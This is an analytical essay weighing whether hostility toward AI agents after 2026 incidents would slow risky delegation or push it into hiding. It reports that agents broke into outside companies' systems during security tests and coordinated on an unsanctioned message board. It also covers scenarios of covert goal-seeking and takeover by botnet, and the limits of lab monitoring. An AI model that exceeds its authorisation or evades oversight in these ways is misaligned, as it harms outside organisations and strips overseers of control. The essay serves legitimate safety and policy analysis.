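# Whether hostility to AI agents would slow delegation in ways that help safety

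## The claim to be judged and the case on each side

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. For example, a chatbot suggests flights, while an agent with a browser, a mailbox and a payment card buys the ticket, and buys another if the airline cancels. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that agents used to finish quickly while a person followed along, but that long unsupervised runs and extensive interaction between agents are increasingly common.

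Delegation means giving an AI agent a task or decision that a person used to handle, along with the authority to carry it out. For example, a purchasing manager delegates a purchase by letting an agent pick the supplier, place the order and pay, but not by asking it for a list of suppliers to choose from.

AI agents sometimes do things that nobody authorised, and in 2026 some of them broke into the computers of outside companies. If this happens again and does more damage, people and firms might refuse to deal with agents or restrict them heavily. One view is that this hostility would slow the transfer of economic work and decisions to AI, which would lower the risk of humans losing influence or control. The opposing view is that automation would continue in places where it is harder to see and nobody is accountable for it.

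Friction is any added cost, delay, check or refusal that an agent or its user meets, such as an extra identity check or a bank's refusal to let agents access its accounts. Delegation is visible when its users declare and log it and a person or firm answers for it. It is hidden when its users conceal it from those who would oversee it, or when no one answers for it. An everyday form of hidden delegation is shadow AI, which is AI that staff use for work without their employer's approval. When friction stops some visible delegation, part of that work may continue as hidden delegation. That part is called the displaced share.

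### The incidents of 2026

A rogue agent is one that acts outside what its operator authorised. This definition leaves motive and blame open, which matters because the word "rogue" is contentious. Ahmed (2026) objects in *‘Going rogue’* that such language suits AI companies, because a public that thinks of agents as autonomous overlooks the responsibility of the people who build them.

The largest incident came in July, when OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during internal security tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. METR, an independent research institute,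 counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack and about 1,200 that exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

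That news prompted Anthropic, a rival developer, to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's models had entered the real systems of three organisations without permission. In the most serious case, they extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, malicious software ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Whether "rogue" is the right word for these models is debatable. Nobody had authorised an attack on real companies, but the neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed quotes, thinks the models just did as people had told them. Anthropic itself puts the episode closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models'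 alignment, meaning their fit with what their developers intend.

None of these incidents became a rogue outbreak, in which a self-sustaining population of rogue agents operates beyond anyone's control. The developers could end the tests, and they did. OpenAI also quarantined the main model's weights, the numerical parameters it needs to run, and Anthropic found no case in which a model had copied itself out. Sourbut (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writing that agents have already broken into systems and out of test environments, while full escape remains hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

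The only evidence about the outbreak itself comes from exercises and forecasts. RAND, an American research organisation, four times ran a crisis game in which uncontrolled agents spread through the world's digital infrastructure and undermined economies and militaries. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a more capable swarm could within six to twelve months be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

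The 2026 incidents are therefore only the closest available comparison to a real outbreak. The known damage was modest, and the agents were taking a test rather than doing real work for anyone. Public reaction to them probably understates the hostility that a real outbreak would provoke, though nobody can say by how much. People can also suspect AI without good evidence. When outages hit Microsoft, United Airlines and others in November, the American homeland security secretary passed on a contact's belief that superintelligence might be responsible, but IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults.

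### Loss of control and gradual disempowerment

"Safety" in this dispute refers to two different dangers. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sets a similar threshold, the point at which an operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. A United Nations scientific panel, as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, asks whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the newspaper's summit that loss of control is already happening, citing events in July. He is right about part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, which the company lost control of for a matter of days before regaining it.

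Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as these stop needing human work and judgement. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that this can happen without AI systems being misaligned, misunderstanding their instructions, revolting or colluding.

In a loss of control, the agent stops doing what people want, whereas in gradual disempowerment it does what its user wants while people in general come to matter less. Speed does not distinguish the two, despite the word "gradual". Loss of control can also develop slowly as human monitoring weakens, as Hindustan Times notes, and thezvi thinks gradual disempowerment could pass the point of no return in well under a decade.

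This complicates the hope that public fear will help safety. A rogue agent draws attention only to the first danger. The second would come from many agents across the economy doing their jobs well, and an agent that handles a firm's purchasing without a mistake gives the public nothing to fear.

### How influence drains away without a revolt

The standard statement of the second danger is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the claim that two mechanisms keep economies, cultures and states broadly producing what people want. People deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to function, so they cannot neglect humans beyond a certain point. People usually overlook this second mechanism because it has never been absent.

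In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national output, and the share of output paid to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms pay people because they need their work, and people spend the money on what they want. States also depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders.

Competition then pushes firms and states to replace people with AI. A human expert takes years to train, while a developer can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. As the systems improve, firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that give it up, and investors notice. States face the same pressure from other states, above all in defence. Expectations speed this up, because a firm that thinks AI will soon do a job has little reason to train people for it, and so needs the AI even more.

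Once human work is no longer needed, the deliberate mechanism weakens along with the implicit one. A strike threat has no force when the employer can replace the workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues compare it to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and depend less on their people. Output could still soar and people could be richer than ever while their share in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs.

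Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state can't simply repair the harm done by the market, because a state that pays its citizens an income out of AI profits gains leverage over them. This moves the problem from the economy to politics. In their account, companies also use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion in favour of further automation. Managers and ministers, each following their own incentives, produce an outcome that few of them would have chosen, without any plot by AI systems.

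The historical evidence that rulers treat people better when they need them is fairly good, but nobody has observed an economy that hardly needs people, so applying the argument to one is extrapolation. thezvi, who is sympathetic to the argument, doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much and gives more weight to people's power to withhold their work or rebel. On either account, people have leverage because they are needed, and delegation reduces that leverage. Slowing delegation could therefore, in principle, slow the loss.

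### A remedy and the incentive to get around it

Section 6.3 of *Gradual Disempowerment* offers a starting point for both views about hostility. It lists three kinds of measure against excessive AI influence. Rules could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in particular domains and restrict its ownership of assets. Taxes on AI revenue could fund redistribution and subsidise human participation in key sectors. The third kind is cultural norms that support human agency and oppose AI that is "overly autonomous or insufficiently accountable".

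A public that shuns agents after an attack comes close to following that last item, the norm against agents with too much autonomy or too little accountability. But the norm still allows an agent with a named owner, a narrow task and a log of its actions. A frightened public may not make that distinction, and could even shun accountable agents most, because they openly identify themselves as agents.

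Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that all the measures they list sacrifice value, and that the more value a measure sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to circumvent it. Companies, for example, may hand authority to AI whatever the law says or intends. Also, if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI and others do not, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have lost the most influence. Delegation in those countries may be entirely open. The paper concludes that such measures will likely serve "mostly as stopgaps", though they may be important steps towards something sturdier.

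Section 6.3 bases its warning about circumvention on incentives and doesn't measure how much restricted activity continues in secret. A restriction can still achieve something when some people evade it, just as governments collect taxes even though many people dodge them. thezvi is more pessimistic about norms in particular, because they bind only humans and run against strong incentives. He thinks they hold only where people can identify and punish violators. He also expects many humans to agree to act as "sock puppets", fronting for an AI that makes the actual decisions. The ability to identify violators matters most here, because hidden delegation removes the visibility that enforcement needs.

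### Whether the public would stand still

In a more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Czech Academy of Sciences, August 2026), Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios assume, explicitly or tacitly, that technological progress will be uninterrupted. He says they include feedback that reinforces the risk but omit feedback that would check it, and that they treat people as onlookers. He expects organised resistance, like that of the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. He uses "social singularity" for the point, before very advanced AI arrives, at which reactions to its expected arrival become strong enough to redirect its development.

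The charge fits *Gradual Disempowerment* only in part. The bluntest version of the assumption comes from a different paper, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, who assume "no external disruptions" in their model. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether humans would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because economic power brings political and cultural power, and they list possible checks in section 6.3. But they don't develop an account of an angry public that acts while it still has leverage. Jedlička makes such a public plausible, though he doesn't claim it would win. He treats outcomes as indeterminate, and says that an upheaval the authorities suppress may entrench the existing order for decades. He also doesn't set out the conditions under which one mechanism would prevail over another. His paper gives good reason to take backlash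 seriously as a possible brake, but it doesn't estimate how strong that brake would be.

### The two arguments as premises

The brake argument needs four premises.

- B1. The delegation that hostility would reach is delegation that raises the risk of gradual disempowerment or loss of control.
- B2. Damage by some rogue agents turns people and firms against AI agents in general.
- B3. This distrust produces friction, and the friction reduces the amount of work and decisions that people hand to agents.
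- B4. The resulting delay lasts long enough, and people make good enough use of it, to lower the risk.

If all four hold, hostility to agents makes the world safer. The displacement argument runs as follows.

- D1. Competition goes on rewarding delegation after the incident, so refusal is costly, and it becomes costlier as agents improve.
- D2. Friction falls mainly on visible delegation, because people can refuse only what they recognise as the work of an agent.
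- D3. A substantial share of the refused visible delegation therefore continues as hidden delegation.
- D4. Task for task, hidden delegation is more dangerous than visible delegation, because fewer people are in a position to notice and correct what goes wrong.
- D5. The extra danger from the displaced share is greater than the reduction in danger from the delegation that really stops.

If these hold, hostility leaves the world less safe than it would otherwise have been.

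The two arguments are partly compatible. Someone who believes in displacement can grant that people will turn against agents (B2) and that firms will report fewer of them. Both sides predict a fall in visible delegation, so evidence of such a fall, however good, cannot decide between them. Showing that some automation continues in secret is not enough either. D1 to D4 could all be true and the brake argument could still be right, provided a good part of the refused work actually stops and hidden delegation is only slightly worse than the visible kind.

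The brake argument can also fail without any displacement. Hostility might keep agents out of travel booking and customer service but have little effect on internal deployment, which is an AI developer's use of its own models inside the company, including for AI research. If most of the risk comes from internal deployment, B1 is false, because hostility would mainly slow the less risky uses.

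## Establish which delegation raises the risk

Premise B1 of the brake argument is that hostility would reach the delegation that makes people less safe. The counts of agents in use that AI companies publish reveal little about risk, so estimating how many agents public anger would remove would be a weak test of this premise. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That number would be the same whether the agents were tidying old code or designing the training of the next model.

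Counting hours has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. At Anthropic, the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. These are hours of computation and tool use, and iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) cautions that they don't prove a matching amount of useful work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the same agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

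The number of agents matters only because it multiplies the danger of handing a given task to each one. An agent that wrongly refuses a loan harms one applicant, but ten thousand copies with the same flaw could shut a whole group of people out of credit.

### Five questions about a handover

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analyse such handovers with principal-agent theory, which covers any case in which a principal gives a task to an agent but can't watch everything the agent does. Political scientists usually apply it to people, such as officials working for a legislature, and worry that the agent will slack off or follow its own interests. An AI system can cause the same trouble without having any interests, because biased training data or a badly specified goal can make its output differ from what the principal wants. Principals also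 look for competent agents, but they struggle to check or overrule an agent that knows far more than they do.

Wuttke and colleagues derive three tensions from this. Assessability concerns whether anyone can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Dependency is the difficulty of taking a task back once an organisation relies on the system. Contestability concerns whether people can challenge a decision and get it changed. The paper is about governments, but a bank or an AI laboratory faces the same tensions.

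Two adjustments make the scheme easier to use on particular cases. The amount of authority comes first, since an opaque agent with no power does little harm. Dependency also splits into two parts, because cancelling a contract takes a day and rebuilding lost expertise takes years. That leaves five questions:

- How much can the agent decide or do without approval, and how much damage could it cause?
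- Can outsiders find out how it decides and judge whether it decides well?
- Can the organisation take the task back and undo what the agent has done?
- Can the people affected put their case to someone who has the power to change the decision?
- Do enough staff still know how to do the work?

Outside scrutiny and the ability to take a task back matter most for preventing loss of control, since somebody has to notice a problem and be able to act on it. Keeping human staff matters most for preventing gradual disempowerment, because people have leverage only while others need their work. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already lists reversibility among the features to consider when selecting systemic risks, as Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*.

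Delegation can become riskier because an agent does its job well, which Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success". The office gives the agent more work and keeps fewer people who can do that work themselves. By the time citizens or officials dislike the results, taking the work back has become slow and expensive. An agent that makes serious mistakes early is safer in this one respect, because the office still has the staff to replace it.

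### How citizens react to the tensions

Wuttke and colleagues tested public reactions in an experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, registering their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessment for bail decisions. Participants saw one of five versions of each description, chosen at random. One version described human officials doing the work, as they do now, and another described an AI system doing it with clear benefits. The other three kept the AI system and its benefits but added a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability. After each description, participants answered questions about their trust in government, their feeling of losing control and whether the state should use more or less AI.

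The version that described only the benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also strengthened the feeling of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Any one of the three warnings pushed trust below its level for human officials. The feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 with human officials to about 5.4 with a warning. Roughly two thirds of the people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI, even though they had also read about the benefits. The three warnings had effects of similar size.

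People reported these feelings minutes after reading about imagined arrangements, so their answers can't show that a government has lost control of anything or that the feelings would last. The experiment also had no version in which people read warnings about the failings of human officials, so part of the effect may come from reading bad news of any kind.

Even so, the result bears on B1. People react strongly to the features that make delegation risky when told about them, so public hostility could in principle be directed at risky delegation. But when nobody mentioned the drawbacks, the efficient system increased trust in the government. People who heard about a break-in by rogue agents would learn about hacking but hardly anything about lost expertise or the lack of appeals.

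### Shopping, lending and government drafting

A shopping agent raises little concern on any of the five questions. It can spend only up to the card's limit, the buyer sees what arrives, most shops accept returns, and people don't forget how to shop. Shopping agents could matter at very large scale, because consumer choice is one way people steer the economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If a few models chose for most households, sellers would start tailoring their offers to what the models pick. But a household that dislikes the arrangement can stop using its agent the same day.

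An agent that approves loans makes decisions about people who never chose to use it. The bank, as principal, can read the agent's logs, reopen a file or change supplier, while a rejected applicant may see only a refusal and a standard reason. Most of the risk therefore depends on whether applicants can effectively contest a refusal. The arrangement is fairly safe if refusals go to a loan officer who has the time and power to reverse them, but the same software is more dangerous in a bank that has dismissed its loan officers.

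When an agent drafts government decisions and an official signs each one, the agent's authority depends on what the official does before signing. Wuttke and colleagues warn that a lack of resources, or people's tendency to trust automated output, can make formal human oversight ineffective. They cite an estimate of around a billion small government transactions a year in the United Kingdom. An official who approves hundreds of drafts a day has in practice delegated the decisions, even though the files still record a human decision. If the ministry also stops training people to draft, it loses the ability to work without the agent. A state that needs fewer officials also has fewer people who can refuse an order, so this case bears directly on gradual disempowerment.

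Shopping agents are the easiest for ordinary people to refuse. A loan applicant can sometimes go to another bank, but a citizen who receives an official letter can't choose another government and may never learn that an agent wrote it. In these three cases, hostility has the most effect where the risk is lowest, which weakens the argument that it would slow delegation in ways that help safety.

### Research agents inside the laboratories

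AI developers also use agents to develop AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. It describes two main scenarios. In the first, a company hands research to a system without knowing that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the system uses the work to gain access and resources. In the second, AI research inside a company accelerates so much that the company accumulates power no outsider can detect or restrain, which could disrupt democratic institutions. Both scenarios are speculative, but they show how using agents to develop AI could lead to loss of control or to a loss of human influence.

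Developers give their internal AI systems a lot of authority. These systems may read a company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that they often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions customers use. Researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request. Kwon and Casper also stress that decisions made during internal deployment determine which systems the public later gets, and when.

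In September, Anthropic published a prototype index to measure how much of this work it has handed over to AI. The index is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". Mint reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

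These figures call for caution, partly because Anthropic designed the measure of its own work and its own models did the grading. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. The scale itself may also explain part of the steep rise. A task counts toward the "leads" share only when it moves from AL3 to AL4, so a modest improvement across many similar tasks can produce a large jump. The word "supervises" also doesn't specify how closely the human checks the work.

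OpenAI made a comparable claim on 6 September, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements, which it calls preliminary. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

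The best outside check comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic from August to October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it regards that share as highly uncertain. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's researchers were using the models mainly as assistants, so if the estimate is even roughly right, AI can speed up AI research considerably while people still direct most of it. In May, METR (2026) had similarly objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked substantial acceleration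 before full automation.

Supervision is already stretched. An automated monitor checks every action agents take on Anthropic's main platform. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a human. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it leaves AI systems doing nearly all the checking of other AI systems. iXBT reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

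The evidence on human skills is weaker. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of juniors among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, although the technical teams kept growing. Anthropic cautions that it was expanding and reorganising at the same time, so the figures can't show that AI caused the fall. At OpenAI, attendance fell this year at several teams' sessions for helping researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Neither company appears to have lost the ability to do research without agents. But experienced supervisors usually start as juniors, so a long drop in junior hiring would eventually leave fewer people able to judge the agents' work.

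### What the law lets outsiders see

Some laws do oblige developers to report on internal deployment. Kwon and Casper compared four legal frameworks as they stood in January 2026.

| Framework | What it provides for internal use | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | No independent verification |
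| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly summaries, incident reports within 72 hours and registration of developers | No independent verification or whistleblower protection |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life | Detailed model reports fall due only when a model goes on the market |
| Proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Power for regulators to request code, data and model weights | Enforcement applies only to systems released externally |

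Where a reporting duty exists, it is weak. In California and New York, the company that runs the systems writes the summaries, which are confidential. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to exercise oversight, but need oversight to compel companies to provide it. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and have access to live monitoring data.

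Invited access has limits too. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, saying it could help rival developers. METR told readers they would have to trust its judgement more than usual, according to Diario Popular. People outside the company have no formal way to contest a decision to hand more research to agents, even though they'd bear some of the consequences. Of the four cases, this one combines the widest authority with the weakest outside scrutiny.

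### Whether hostility can reach the laboratories

A shop can turn away a shopping agent, and a customer can insist on speaking to a person, but outsiders can't refuse a research agent that works on its developer's own servers. Stix and colleagues also expect that companies may scale back external deployment for competitive advantage, which would leave them even less exposed to customers' opinions.

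Hostility could even make matters worse, because if customers used fewer agents, the computing power that now serves them would become available for research. IFP, an American think tank, wants to move resources the other way. It proposes that policymakers set thresholds for dangerous automated AI research and encourage any company that exceeds one to shift computing power and talent to serving users, building applications or making AI research safer. If the public rejects agents, serving users becomes a less attractive alternative. Computing power moves easily between uses. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, other models took up about 85% of the capacity that Astra-class training and experiments gave up in the following week.

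Defenders of the brake argument can reply that hostility reaches the laboratories indirectly. Lost sales could reduce research funding if investors didn't make up the difference. Hostility could also reach the laboratories through their staff. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that public anxiety gained momentum in September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged slower development. Anthropic also repeated its plan to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to employees'. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had already called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

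These events show that the laboratories respond to pressure, but they are poor evidence of how hostile customers would affect them. The warnings came from people inside the companies, and public alarm was at least as much a result of their concern as a cause of it. OpenAI paused some of its training because it discovered that agents had compromised its systems. An incident can therefore slow internal research even if nobody refuses to deal with agents, so that slowdown doesn't support the brake argument.

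The political route is more promising in principle, because only governments can compel a laboratory to open its research to inspection. California and New York have passed laws that cover internal deployment, and OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. But Ghaffary reports that in September President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. For the laboratories, B1 therefore depends on whether anger at the agents people encounter leads to political demands about the agents used inside laboratories, which a boycott of shopping agents wouldn't bring about by itself.

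## Check whether one rogue agent turns people against all agents

A shopper who reads about the break-in at Hugging Face could still trust a grocery agent from a different company. If customers distrusted only the offending model or its developer, they would switch suppliers and total delegation would hardly fall. The brake argument therefore needs premise B2, that damage by some rogue agents turns people and firms against agents in general.

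Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described algorithm aversion, people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms a human. People don't start out hostile, though. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's, although the preference weakens when the alternative is their own judgement or when they are experienced forecasters. Algorithm aversion is a reaction to the algorithm that made the mistake, whereas B2 is about whether people turn against all the other agents too.

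### An assistant that sabotages the office

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether blame spreads from one agent to others. They ran two experiments, with about 720 and 684 American participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant read a short story about an office assistant, either an AI or a human, that does calculations, looks things up and writes summaries. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts its colleagues' work, and many of them get into trouble for poor performance. In the other version, the assistant downloads ordinary work software and the day passes normally.

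Participants then rated both the assistant and its group from 1 to 7 on how likely each was to do wrong (for instance, by breaking the law despite orders not to), how likely each was to do good, and how much moral concern each deserved. The ratings for doing wrong matter most for B2.

In the first experiment, the assistant had no name and the group was narrow, either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. Sabotage raised the wrongdoing rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. These increases did not differ significantly, so people generalised about human assistants in much the same way.

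In the second experiment, the assistant was called Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, sabotage raised the rating of all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was a human, the rating of all humans barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. This difference accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.04), which is conventionally between a small and a medium effect. Participants also gave AIs in general less credit for good behaviour (4.95 to 4.73) and considered them less deserving of moral concern (4.28 to 3.65).

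Ezal the AI's wrongdoing rating rose by 2.79 points and the rating for AIs in general rose by 1.10, so about two fifths of the increase carried over. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to do wrong than humans in general. The "double standard" in the title concerns how far a single offence shifts opinion, and people may learn more from an AI's offence because they already know that some humans behave badly. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people lack the experience to have stable moral expectations of AI. If they are right, the effect should shrink as people get used to a mixture of good and bad agents.

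The explanation remains uncertain because the second experiment changed several things. The assistant had a name, the groups were broader, and everyone rated both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have kept one bad employee from hurting people's opinion of humans in general.

### Why people lump AI systems together

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) propose a mechanism based on 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. Psychologists have long found that people see members of an outgroup, a group they don't belong to, as more alike than members of their own group. Longoni and colleagues argue that people see AI systems as an outgroup. If all algorithms seem alike, people will treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about others, more than they would treat one clerk's carelessness as evidence about clerks in other offices.

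In one study, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Similar gaps appeared in a nationally representative sample (4.81 against 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 against 4.78). Each gap was about a third of a standard deviation. Scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference to the gap, so there is little reason to expect a firm's technical staff to react differently.

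Nobody in these comparisons read about a system that worked, so part of the gap could come from an existing belief that algorithms are worse at such jobs. Longoni and colleagues address this with a study in which some participants also learned that different states use different contractors and that the algorithms have very little in common. These participants' estimate for the next algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. A general dislike of algorithms should have kept the estimate high despite that information.

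Telling people that systems differ is therefore one way to keep hostility toward one from spreading to others. People may be harder to convince of this when the systems are AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, yet both disclosed break-ins by their models within weeks of each other. Agents that run on the same model can also share its flaws, so treating them alike is sometimes reasonable.

Human oversight also removed the effect. When the second algorithm only made an initial calculation and a person made the final decision, participants rated the likelihood of error at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm acting alone and 4.60 for a person. Similarly, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports survey evidence that Americans are generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks but largely don't want it to operate without human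 oversight.

This seems to help the brake argument, because it suggests that people could turn against unsupervised agents while accepting AI tools that leave the decision to a person. But the participants had only a description of the oversight, and that description would also fit an official who approves hundreds of drafts a day. A firm could calm its customers by adding a human sign-off at the end of the process and still delegate as much as before.

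How an incident is described also affects how far distrust spreads. In a further study with 299 people, Longoni and colleagues presented the same scandal as the work of an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants thought another algorithm was more likely to fail (5.14) than another brand (4.21), and they mostly attributed the brand's failure to human decisions. Ahmed complains that talk of agents "going rogue" suits AI companies. Such talk may take blame off the company responsible, but it probably also spreads distrust to every other company's agents. A headline about OpenAI's poor security would do less damage to the rest of the industry.

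People who were uncomfortable with new technology generalised more, while those who were fairly comfortable with it showed no clear difference between algorithms and humans. The heaviest users of agents are probably comfortable with new technology, so distrust may spread least among the people who delegate most.

### From a short story to a lasting attitude

Participants in these experiments answered a few minutes after reading about a system they had never used. Their answers can't show whether the attitude lasts a month, whether it survives using a product that saves them an hour a day, or what people would actually do. Longoni and colleagues came closest to measuring behavior by asking about intentions. On a seven-point scale, people who had read about an algorithm's failure were between half a point and one point less inclined to apply for public services from an agency that used an algorithm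 than people who had read the equivalent story about a human. But an intention to avoid a hypothetical agency is weak evidence about whether people would give up a useful agent. The samples were also American, and trust in AI varies between countries.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They made 7,200 decisions in total about whether to accept the AI's output or act on their own. The AI had a different, fixed accuracy in each task, but people carried some of their opinion of it from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of a task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they revised their estimates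 in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its work.

This is better evidence for B2 than a rating scale, but it also gives a reason to doubt B2. If bad impressions carry over from one task to another, so do good ones, and a person whose agent has booked twenty trips correctly will judge the news of a break-in with that record in mind. Slow updating also means that a single report should change that person's opinion only a little.

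Biswas and colleagues used the same AI throughout. By their summary, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Both experiments concern wrong answers. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, notes that most research on trust examines systems that recommend or inform rather than act. A wrong forecast is easier to dismiss than a deleted folder or an emptied account, so these experiments may understate how strongly people would react to agents.

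### Whether trust comes back

A scare that passes in two weeks does little to support the brake argument. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* tracked people's use of advice over several days. People took less advice from inaccurate algorithms than from equally inaccurate humans, but the difference was largest at the start and tended to fade.

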